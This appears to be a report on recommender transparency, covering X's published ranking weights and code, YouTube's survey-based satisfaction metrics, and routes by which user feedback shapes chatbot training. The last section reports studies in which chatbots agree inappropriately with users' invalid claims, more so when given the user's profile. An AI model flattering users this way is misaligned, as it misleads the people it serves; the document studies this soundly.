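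| Predicted response | Weight in 2023 | Value in likes | Weight in August 2026 | Value in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet or repost | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| Copied link | – | – | about 20 | about 40 |
| Report | −369 | −738 | about −234 | about −468 |

The value of a reply fell from 27 likes to 10, which may be a retreat from rewarding arguments. But different models produced the predictions in the two years. If the new model gives higher probabilities of a reply, replies could have the same influence as before despite the lower weight.

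*X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X added a page called "Under the Hood" because X said it wanted people to be able to work out for themselves whether the platform was limiting their reach. Users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file there listing any labels that X's systems attached to their account or posts. Code alone could not provide this, because it concerns what the live system did to one person. But the file comes from X, and users can't check it against an independent record.

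*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, lists what X still withheld in August, including the prompts its language model uses to classify posts, the production parameters of Phoenix (the ranking model), some of the filtering rules, and the auction that selects advertisements. Several severity cutoffs for violations appear as 9.99, apparently a placeholder. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some systems themselves, including the ranker. Without the production parameters, their ranker would have the same design as X's but score posts differently.

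In August X published the weights it had withheld in January for security reasons, so it must have come to regard the danger as tolerable. Narayanan had written in 2023 that the risk of gaming was no argument in principle against transparency, because a company can detect manipulation and make its ranking more resistant to it.

X appears to have taken that route. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, describes labels that X added in November 2026 for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Another check looks for people asking others to copy a link, which was worth 40 likes in August's table. The timing suggests that some users had read the table and acted on it, although people begged for replies long before anyone published a weight.

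### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The weights in the formula apply to predictions about what one particular viewer will do, not to a running count of what people have done to a post. Dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that one report cancels 468 likes. Malk made the same mistake on the day of the release, telling his followers in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post".

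Suppose the model estimates that a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post, a 1 per cent chance of replying, a 0.1 per cent chance of copying its link and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it.

| Predicted response | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Copied link | 0.001 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Report | 0.0001 | −234 | −0.0234 |

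These four terms add up to 0.0716. The weight on a report is hundreds of times larger than the weight on a like, but reports are so unlikely that the report term subtracts only about a quarter of what the other three contribute. Similarly, a copied link adds less than a like because it has 40 times the weight but is 50 times less likely.

An actual report may lead the model to predict more reports from other viewers, but it does not directly subtract 234 from the post's score. If the predicted probability for the next viewer doubles to 0.0002, the score falls to 0.0482, a loss of about a third. The score stays the same if the probability does. How much a report changes the prediction depends on the model's parameters, which X has not published.

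The figure of 468 can be used correctly to compare predicted probabilities. A viewer who is certain to like a post adds 0.5 to its total, and a 1 in 468 chance that the same viewer will report it subtracts 0.5. In the example, a report chance of about 1 in 2,460 would bring the total to zero. A chance of a report that looks negligible can therefore push a post far down a viewer's feed, and a post that upsets one group of viewers may rank low in their feeds while ranking high in everyone else's.

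The figure also went out of date within months. Mick, who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, found that by early December 2026 a like counted 0.708 while a report still counted −234. The ratio had fallen to about 331 because the weight on likes had risen.

Measured in likes, the penalty for "not interested" rose over the past week but has fallen since August. Mick reports that the weight went from −53.07 to −55.72 in a week, which raised the penalty from 75 likes to 79. In August the weight was only −43.2, but a like then counted 0.5, so the penalty was worth 86 likes. Mick also explains that the weight multiplies a guess about whether the user will tap "not interested" and is not a fixed penalty for each tap.

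### Following the feed backwards

Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, published the most thorough study of X's code in November 2026. Few studies inspect source code directly. A 2025 review they cite found only one, on news apps, among 176 studies of algorithms. They examined the September 2025 release rather than the 2026 rewrite because X's help pages still referred to the older code and they had begun work before the rewrite appeared.

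The release runs to about 615,000 lines. Reading it all from the start would take too long and would still miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere, so the two researchers started at the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source. They used X's public statements to choose which parts to inspect, then checked that each part was connected to the feed X actually serves. Next, they followed every signal upstream until it ended inside the repository or led outside it, and assigned each component to one of four classes.

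| Class | What a reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula that puts a user's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers in use | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III: interface only | A request to an outside system and the form of the answer | Grok's labels for each post |
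| IV: opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

They illustrate this with a reply by a paying subscriber, considered for someone who does not follow the author. About 35 sources supply posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and settings outside the published code determine which sources run. A fixed rule removes posts older than 48 hours, which a reader can verify from the code alone. Other systems then attach the author's subscription status and, if X has switched the feature on, Grok's labels.

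A ranking model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of response. The code adds up the predictions using the unpublished weights, then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. That leaves 56 per cent of the original score, unless X has changed the default factors. Four further filters can remove the post if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

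The published code shows much of a post's route through the system, but the release leaves out the model that scores the post. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such gaps, where code that the feed depends on needs something the release does not contain.

| Missing from the release | Dead ends | What a reader cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking models Navi and Phoenix | 2 | How the system scores a post |
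| The services, settings and data behind the interest and reputation scores | 2 | How much these scores affect ranking |
| Grok's prompts and model, its label definitions, and its topic codes | 3 | How a post comes to count as spam or "low quality" |
| The sources of the evergreen lists and of the gold, grey and legacy verification badges | 3 | Who or what selects these posts and accounts |
| The product behind a video carousel | 1 | Which rules apply to its videos |
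| The values of the 30 engagement weights, and the on/off switches | 2 | Which responses X rewards, and which components run at all |

The total of 13 dead ends depends on how one counts, because all 30 engagement weights count as one and Grok's labels count as three. The total is less informative than the pattern, which is that a reader can't inspect most of the parts that filter and rank posts.

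X rebuilt its feed in 2025 but left parts of the old one in the repository. This leftover code refers to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define anywhere, including 17 engagement weights from the 2023 ranking system. If the researchers hadn't checked whether the code was connected to the live feed, they would have reported the settings as missing pieces of a working system, when they were part of an old system that the released feed no longer used.

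The 2025 code has Grok label posts as left, right or neutral, which is similar to the political counts that Twitter deleted in 2023. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for measurement and does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But if X turns on the logging, the code can record how many posts of each kind a particular user received. The release does not show whether anyone uses these records, for launch decisions or anything else.

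"Evergreen" posts raise a similar problem. The 2025 code includes extra ways to show users posts from an "evergreen" list, all switched off by default, but it doesn't include the criteria for adding posts to the list. Readers can see that X built a way to promote selected posts, but not how it selects them or whether it ever turned the feature on.

The researchers ask for a file of the settings in use, descriptions of the language model's prompts and error rates, a list of the code the feed runs, and new releases whenever the live system changes. They warn that even with the prompts, Grok's labels would not be reproducible, because the model may give a different answer the second time. An auditor would also need the stored labels. The August 2026 release included engagement weights for the rewritten system but still lacked the prompts and the production model.

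Their conclusions apply only to the released code. They could not observe which parts X had switched on, how often a filter acted, or how any of it affected the feeds people saw. They used Claude to trace references through the files, then checked each claim about the code themselves against a public archived copy.

### What happened to the paid boost

The boost for paying subscribers shows how a design change can make an effect harder to check even while the code stays public. In March 2023, Twitter multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. A subscriber's post with a score of 0.03 would reach 0.12 in a follower's feed and pass a non-subscriber's post at 0.10. A post could usually reach strangers only if someone in their network had liked it or followed its author, but subscribers' posts were exempt. In July 2023, Twitter added smaller multipliers,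 1.1 and 1.3, for creators eligible to sell subscriptions.

By September 2025 these boosts had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran. X may still favour people who pay, however, because Bekavac and Mayer found that the ranking model still receives the author's subscription status as an input. If paying subscribers' posts tend to get more responses, the model can learn to score them higher, and the code will not show by how much. The effect could be larger than the old multiplier, close to zero or even negative.

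The researchers describe a test that would settle whether the model boosts paying subscribers' posts: take a set of posts, change only the author's subscription status, and compare the model's scores. Only X can run this test, and it could do so in an afternoon. The result could have legal consequences because, as Messing noted in 2023, American regulators might treat a paid boost as advertising that needs a label.

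Subscription status still had a visible effect elsewhere in the 2025 release, which someone who checked only the main feed would have missed. An older recommendation service places subscribers' posts first by default, and the code for push notifications still calls it.

### Does the public code match the running code?

After the August release, a commenter on Slashdot asked whether anyone could be sure that X was running the published code. Another expected the general codebase to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can pull on a live system. Messing had seen no sign in 2023 that the published parts were inauthentic. But a feed also depends on settings, trained parameters and a constant supply of data, and a company could publish its real code while these determine most of what users see.

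Users can learn little about the engagement weights by looking at the feed. If one post appears above another, it may have had a higher chance of a like, or a slightly higher chance of a reply, and X publishes neither probability. Almost any set of weights could produce the order on the screen, given the right probabilities. A single feed therefore can't show that the published weights are wrong. More informative tests need many accounts or a controlled experiment.

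Fixed rules are easier to test. If the code drops every post older than 48 hours and an older one appears, something other than that code put it there. But the 2025 feed included a video carousel whose code X had not released, so an old video could have come from the carousel even if X was running the published rule. The time limit has also varied between releases. Engadget described a limit of one day in the January 2026 code, while Mick gives 48 hours for December.

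X may not run a single system that the published code could match. In the 2025 code, settings can differ between groups of users in an experiment, so two people could have different weights on the same morning and X could truthfully publish either set. Mick ran into a related problem in December. Every part of the new penalty for reply-baiting seemed to be active except the last switch, which is not in the public code. Publishing the code was supposed to make guessing unnecessary, but Mick had to guess whether the switch was on. He sensibly guessed that it was, because X would be unlikely to look up labels for 200 posts each time it built a feed and then ignore them.

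Faults can also make a live system behave differently from its design. In July 2026 X fixed a fault in its recommendations that may have filled feeds with accounts people did not follow, according to MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026). While the fault lasted, even an honest description of the intended ranking would have been wrong about the actual feed.

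Musk offered a remedy on 15 July, writing that X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a security review. The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026) reported that X would also invite third parties to verify that the public code matched the code on its servers. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Musk repeated the promise on 25 July and gave August as the date. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), noted that X had still not named an auditor, explained how the audit would work or said how it would keep the public code up to date.

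The August release covered only the For You feed, with the omissions already described, and not the entire codebase. News searches up to early December 2026 turned up no report that the outside check had taken place. An audit could be under way in private, but an unannounced audit gives readers no reason to trust the code.

If the check does happen, its value will depend on what the auditors compare. The September 2025 release left out the real values of the 30 weights, so auditors could have matched every line of public code to the servers without learning anything about those values. They would also need to see the settings and the trained model, or some form of cryptographic proof that these produced a given feed.

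Auditors would also need to repeat their checks as the ranking changes. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes to the ranking on 20 October. In Mick's record, the weight on "not interested" changed four times between August and early December. The first two changes were increases of exactly 10 per cent, which looks like someone experimenting with the number by hand. X had replaced the August formula by the end of September, so an auditor's approval of the August weights would have been out of date by then.

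## Judging a claim to optimise for satisfaction: YouTube

X has published weights that outsiders can argue about, but YouTube has mainly published a goal. On its current help page, YouTube tells video makers that its recommendation algorithm aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". The page lists many signals, including viewing history, likes, "not interested" clicks and survey responses, but no weights.

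A stated goal is harder to check than a table of weights because it contains no numbers that could be wrong. But YouTube has also explained how it measures satisfaction, and engineers at Google, its owner, have published papers on the ranking system. Readers can use these sources to see what the word "satisfaction" leaves unspecified.

### From views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. YouTube then switched to favouring watch time. When it announced the change, it told video makers that it was looking at the whole viewing session, including whatever a person watched next. Neither shortening a video so that more people finished it nor padding it out would therefore help.

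In a 2021 post for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow, its vice president of engineering, wrote that views fell by 20 per cent immediately after the change. The 2012 announcement said that total viewing time rose, without giving a figure. The fall in views is good evidence that YouTube changed its ranking, since renaming the old system would not have reduced views by a fifth. It is weaker evidence that viewers were better off. People may also watch for longer and regret it. Goodrow mentions staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

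YouTube already treated watch time as a measure of satisfaction in 2012. It wrote in its announcement, "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier", and added that longer viewing would create more opportunities for revenue. Goodrow's post calls even a click a strong sign that the viewer will find a video satisfying. Readers therefore need to know which measure YouTube means each time it uses the word "satisfaction".

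*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system YouTube used when it optimised for watch time. The ranking model estimated how long a person would watch a video if shown it. According to a summary of the paper, the model used weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of showings without a click. The weighted version counts each click in proportion to the time watched, and each showing without a click once.

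Suppose YouTube shows each of two invented videos 100 times.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Odds of a click | Weighted odds | Minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis highlights | 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Misleading thumbnail | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The weighted model ranks the tennis highlights above the misleading video, while a model trained on clicks would do the opposite. The weighted odds are close to the actual minutes watched per showing as long as clicks are rare, but the calculation doesn't include whether viewers liked what they watched.

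### Surveys and valued watchtime

YouTube began using surveys to fill that gap in January 2017. In a Reuters report carried by Arab News that November, Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, said the idea came to him after watching a speech by the writer David Foster Wallace. He thought the speech was very good, but found nothing in YouTube's data to show how much he had liked it.

YouTube was surveying nearly 10 per cent of users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video they had seen in the past week on a five-point scale, with "about average" in the middle. YouTube also reduced the influence of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people use them for different reasons. But satisfaction was a new signal in a system whose chief goal, according to the report, was still to maximise viewing time.

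Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported on two newer internal metrics in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was meant to identify videos that did more than keep people on their phones. People familiar with the plans said that the company had not settled how quality watch time worked, although both metrics already influenced search results, advertising and payments to video makers.

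A spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured with surveys, shares, likes and dislikes, among other things. Her date is earlier than the one Reuters gave, and her list includes the thumbs ratings that YouTube had supposedly played down. The two accounts may describe different stages of one change, and YouTube could have given the ratings less weight without dropping them. Still, within two years "satisfaction" had meant both a survey answer and a mixture of survey answers and clicks on buttons.

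Goodrow's 2021 post gives the clearest definition, under the name "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and counts their watch time as valued only if they give it four or five. Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict how everyone else would have answered. It keeps some answers out of the training data and compares them with the model's predictions.

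Suppose a viewer watches three YouTube videos: 30 minutes of one she would give three stars, 20 minutes of one she would give four, and 10 minutes of one she would give two. Her watch time is 60 minutes, but her valued watchtime is 20, because only the second video would get at least four stars. If she doesn't answer the survey, the model has to predict her ratings. If it estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would give the second video at least four stars, YouTube could count 70 per cent of its 20 minutes, or 14, as valued. It could also count all 20, because a high rating is more likely than not. Goodrow's post does not specify which method YouTube uses.

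The current help page doesn't mention valued watchtime. In an interview reported in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025), Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said the company uses likes, dislikes, survey responses and other signals to learn how viewers "feel about the time they're spending". His list is close to the one the spokeswoman gave in 2019, and it doesn't show whether the 2021 definition still applies.

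### How YouTube's engineers combined the predictions

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube combined engagement and satisfaction into one score. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, a model predicted engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. The system combined these predictions by "weighted multiplication". Engineers tuned the weights by hand to do well on both engagement and satisfaction, but the paper does not give their values.

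The team tested a new network design on YouTube's live traffic. The design contains several small sub-networks, called experts, and each prediction uses its own mixture of them. The table compares each version with the smaller standard network.

| Network | Multiplications per prediction | Time spent watching recommended videos | Survey ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger standard network | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
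| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

The 3.07 per cent gain in survey ratings is weaker support for a claim about satisfaction than it looks, because a larger standard network also produced more than half of it. At equal size, the new design adds about 1.2 percentage points. The experiment compared network designs rather than objectives, so it does not show what YouTube gained by ranking for satisfaction. Measuring that would require comparing feeds with and without the satisfaction predictions.

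Goodrow wrote two years later that the system "doesn't follow a set formula". His example is a person who shares every video, even those they rate one or two stars, so the system learns that their shares should have little effect on its recommendations. A fixed formula can have the same result. If the model predicts the same chance of a share for every video, the share term changes all of that person's scores equally and doesn't affect the order. The example shows that the predictions are personal, but not that there are no weights to disclose.

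*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how YouTube later replaced its formula with a small neural network of roughly 10,000 parameters. The network uses the predictions about a viewer's behaviour and details such as the viewer's demographics and the video's topic. It trains continuously on the past few days of viewing and learns which videos lead to the most satisfaction later, including on other parts of YouTube.

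Formally, the system maximises a primary objective, satisfaction with the videos watched, while keeping each secondary objective above a minimum. It multiplies each secondary objective by a weight and recalculates those weights during training. One change to the network's design shifted a secondary objective by 13.15 per cent when the weights were fixed, but by 1.46 per cent when they were recalculated.

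This makes it harder to say how much surveys count, because the balance is spread across a network that keeps changing. A useful disclosure could instead define the primary objective, name the secondary ones and give the minimum for each. Wu and colleagues do not name the secondary objectives. For the primary one, they refer readers to a metric in an earlier Google paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021), and call their own reward "similar" to that metric. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues do not name the platform they studied.

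The launch results did move in the stated direction. A simplified version raised YouTube's satisfaction metric by 0.21 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38), and an improved model of how people browse a list added 0.66 per cent. But the experiments ran for only weeks, and the metric is supposed to measure long-term satisfaction. At Facebook, a two-year comparison reversed the result seen after one month.

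Another of their experiments shows why the scope of a metric matters. The full system credits a video only with the satisfaction it adds beyond what the viewer would have had by ignoring the recommendations. When the engineers removed this adjustment, satisfaction from the watch page's recommendations rose by 0.2 per cent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 per cent. A team responsible only for that page could have truthfully reported an improvement even though the change lowered satisfaction across YouTube.

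### Two rankings that both optimise for satisfaction

A company can produce very different rankings from the same survey and the same predictions. Suppose a viewer has two videos to choose from, and the ranking score multiplies the minutes she is likely to watch by the chance that she would give four or five stars. The company can give the survey prediction more weight by raising it to a higher power.

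| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of four or five stars | Minutes × chance | Minutes × chance³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long compilation of game highlights | 20 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| A short guide to fixing a bicycle brake | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The compilation ranks higher with the first formula and the repair guide with the second. The order flips when the power reaches about 1.7. A company could use either formula and truthfully say that it ranks videos by satisfaction, as measured in surveys of its users.

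The first formula is expected valued watchtime, if that means minutes multiplied by the chance of a high rating. It ranks the compilation first, although the viewer would probably not rate it highly, because 40 per cent of 20 minutes is more than 90 per cent of 5. Valued watchtime therefore still partly measures time, and a platform can raise it by showing longer videos as well as better ones. It also gives five stars the same credit as four, and three stars the same credit as one.

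OpenAI's stated shift to long-term user satisfaction leaves the same choice open. To judge YouTube's claim, an outsider would need the formula for combining the predictions or, now that a network combines them, a test showing how many recommendations change when engineers remove the survey predictions. The Google papers include neither the formula nor such a test.

### Who answers the survey

Surveys add information that viewing time lacks. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues analysed more than two million interactions that users had rated from one to five. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but those who had finished the same share often gave very different ratings, a difference that a system using only completion would have missed.

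The difficulty is that few people answer. Only about 2 per cent of surveys on that platform got a response. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that another video service showed a questionnaire on about 0.5 per cent of views and got a response to fewer than 2 per cent of those questionnaires, or less than one answer for every 10,000 views. YouTube has not published its response rate. The Reuters figure of nearly 10 per cent counts the users surveyed, and far fewer may have replied.

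People who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that response rates rose with satisfaction on an unnamed Google platform. Suppose YouTube sends a survey to 20,000 viewers, of whom half would give a video five stars and half would give it two. If 3 per cent of the satisfied viewers reply and 1 per cent of the others do, YouTube gets 300 fives and 100 twos. The overall response rate is 2 per cent, and the average rating among those who reply is 4.25, compared with 3.5 among all the viewers surveyed.

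To correct for this, the Google team trained a second model to predict how likely each person was to answer, then weighted each answer by the inverse of that probability. In the example, each five-star answer would count as 33 viewers and each two-star answer as 100, which restores the even split. In a live test, the corrected predictions reduced unsatisfying experiences, most of all among people who rarely answered surveys.

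The correction depends on accurately predicting who will reply to the survey. If the model's data doesn't distinguish two viewers, but the annoyed one closes the survey, the correction can't account for the missing unhappy answer. The engineers limited how large or small a correction could be to keep training stable, and accepted that some bias would remain.

Such corrections can make a large difference. *USM* (2024), which covers another platform, reports how well its model could tell satisfied from dissatisfied responses, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the quarter of surveys with the lowest predicted chance of an answer, a correction raised the score from 0.71 to 0.855.

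YouTube's check against held-back answers can't fully establish how good its predictions are. Those answers all come from people who chose to respond, so the model could do well on the check and still be wrong about the majority who didn't. YouTube also hasn't published the result. One platform reported a weak correlation at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, which shows that such predictions can be poor, but that finding may not apply to YouTube.

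### When satisfied viewers are the problem

Even a perfect survey would measure only what viewers think of a video. Arab News quotes Goodrow as admitting in 2017 that people "report satisfaction on quite a variety of things", including videos claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. If a viewer rated one of those among the best of the week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely.

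Loyal audiences make this worse, according to Bergen and Shaw. Fans click "like" on their favourite stars' videos and praise them in surveys. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five most recent videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Groups can also push ratings down, as when crowds of viewers disliked YouTube's December 2018 review of the year in protest at the company's policies.

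YouTube overrules the satisfaction signals in some cases. Human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading, insensitive or potentially harmful, and a model trained on their judgements rates the rest of the site's videos. YouTube then demotes "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. According to Goodrow's post, after this began in 2019, Americans spent 70 per cent less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

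Goodrow also argues that satisfaction and responsibility seldom conflict, because surveys show that borderline content satisfies only a very small share of viewers. But a personalised system is designed to find the few viewers who will like a video, and their satisfaction would lead it to recommend more borderline content to them. These viewers are the reason for a separate penalty on such content, and a company that described its ranking only as maximising satisfaction would leave that penalty out of its description.

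### What happens when viewers press the buttons

Outsiders can test YouTube's feedback buttons, though they cannot make YouTube send them its surveys. Zhao and colleagues counted dismissals among their satisfaction signals, so a system that ranks for satisfaction should respond when a viewer rejects a recommendation. Two studies tested this and reached different conclusions about which button works best.

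Ricks and McCrosky ran the earlier study for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and published it in 2022 as *Does This Button Work?* Volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every recommended video. Pressing it triggered one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, which the researchers had assigned to each volunteer at random. They measured how closely later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. "Don't recommend channel" worked best, but volunteers generally found YouTube's controls ineffective.

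Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used simulated viewers instead, a method known as a sock-puppet audit. In August 2022 they ran 140 automated accounts, one of which failed. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, opposition to religion, the political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11 per cent to 20–37 per cent. Each account then tried to remove the topic, using a single method for 40 rounds.

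| Method | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Click "Not interested" on a recommendation | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Dislike videos already watched | −45% |
| Watch neutral news instead | −38% |
| Open recommended videos and dislike them | −30% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% |

Each combination of topic and method had just five accounts, and the researchers recorded ten homepage recommendations from each. The 88 per cent is therefore a fall from about 57 unwanted videos to 7, out of 200. That effect is clear, but the differences between the weaker methods are less reliable, since the share of unwanted videos rose by 32 per cent for accounts that only refreshed the page.

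The studies probably disagree about the best button partly because they measured different things. In the audit, "Don't recommend channel" almost eliminated the rejected channels, but other channels on the same topic still supplied 16 to 24 per cent of recommendations. That is a weak result if the aim is to remove a topic. It would look much better on Mozilla's measure, because the videos most like a rejected one often come from the same channel.

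The viewers also behaved differently. Mozilla's volunteers could reject one video and then watch something similar, or use YouTube's own buttons as well as Mozilla's. The simulated viewers only rejected one topic, repeatedly, in a session that took less than six hours on average. Liu and colleagues measured a button's effect under ideal conditions, while Mozilla came closer to measuring its effect for people who use YouTube normally.

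Where recommendations appear also matters, because no method significantly reduced unwanted ones beside a video that was already playing. The researchers always measured these beside the same video, which was on the unwanted topic, and they suggest that the current video influences that list more than the viewer's past feedback does. A claim that YouTube responds to "not interested" clicks could therefore be true of the homepage but misleading about the recommendations beside a video.

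Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults who used YouTube. After adjusting for age and gender, they estimated that 44 per cent did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Mozilla found that people were more than twice as likely to reject a recommendation when the button was in plain view. The number of rejections YouTube records therefore depends on where it puts the button as well as on how satisfied its viewers are.

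## Finding where user feedback enters a chatbot's training

Chatbots, like YouTube, have feedback buttons. A developer can use the clicks as a reward signal, to choose training examples, or to decide which version to release. A published list of reward weights covers only the reward signals, so it could be accurate and still leave out most of the ways users' reactions shape a chatbot.

### Six ways to use a reaction

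| Route | What the developer does | Would a list of reward weights show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Keeps answers that users seem to like and trains the model to imitate them | No |
| Preference pairs | Trains a reward model on people's choices between two answers | Only the reward model's weight, not whose choices it learned from |
| Direct reward | Predicts users' reactions and adds the prediction to the reward | Yes |
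| Selection at chat time | Generates several answers and sends the one with the best predicted reaction | No |
| Launch decisions | Releases the version that does best with users in an A/B test | No |
| Memory | Adds what it knows about a user to the prompt, ahead of the question | No |

Meta uses several of these routes for the chatbot characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. The researchers trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, leaving a heart, leaving a thumbs-up, leaving a thumbs-down, and writing a comment. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards, so they used two of them, continuation and thumbs-up, to choose training examples. For each prompt taken from recent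 conversations, the system generates several answers, ranks them by score and keeps the best one if it passes a threshold. The next version of the model learns to imitate the kept answers.

On that account, Meta could truthfully say that it does not reward these characters for thumbs-ups in reinforcement learning, even though users' reactions help determine what the model imitates. Those reactions also affect releases, because Meta runs an A/B test of engagement on each new version, typically for a week and with 10 per cent of traffic in each group. The main reward comes from a model of annotators' preferences, but it is also partly about engagement, because Meta asked the annotators which answer was more engaging.

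Training a reward model on preference pairs normally requires two answers to the same prompt, whereas a thumbs-up applies to one. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting up the pairs in a public dataset, so that each prompt kept one answer, marked good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3 per cent less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the pairs themselves. A developer can therefore build a "preference model" from ordinary thumbs ratings, and should specify whose preferences it predicts when listing such a model in a disclosure.

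The choice of raters can change what the model learns. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets to see whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. The gap is modest, and agreeing is often right because many users' claims are true. But the datasets differed sharply when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while raters for Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study diverse values, favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

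A company can optimise a chatbot for users' reactions through its launch decisions, even if no reward signal uses those reactions. If it tests eight versions whose effects on engagement vary at random and releases the one with the highest engagement, that version will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean of the eight. The company can then repeat the process with the next batch. Han and colleagues suggest using their model that predicts hearts in a similar way. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in actual hearts, so Meta could use it to block any version likely to get fewer hearts. The Chinese platform RedNote also judged its AI search tool partly by engagement in a live A/B test, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026).

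Memory changes only the text a model reads before answering, not its parameters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages from invented users, designed to elicit agreement with claims the models should have corrected or qualified. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Because this was a stress test with synthetic users, the figures don't measure how often real assistants flatter people they remember. But they show that the same model, trained with the same rewards, can flatter one person more than another.

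### What the weights multiply

When a developer does add users' reactions to the reward, the usual formula for the total is:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ − βd

Each r is an answer's score on one signal, and each w is that signal's weight. The last term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The drift, d, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. An answer that has become twice as likely has a drift of 0.69.

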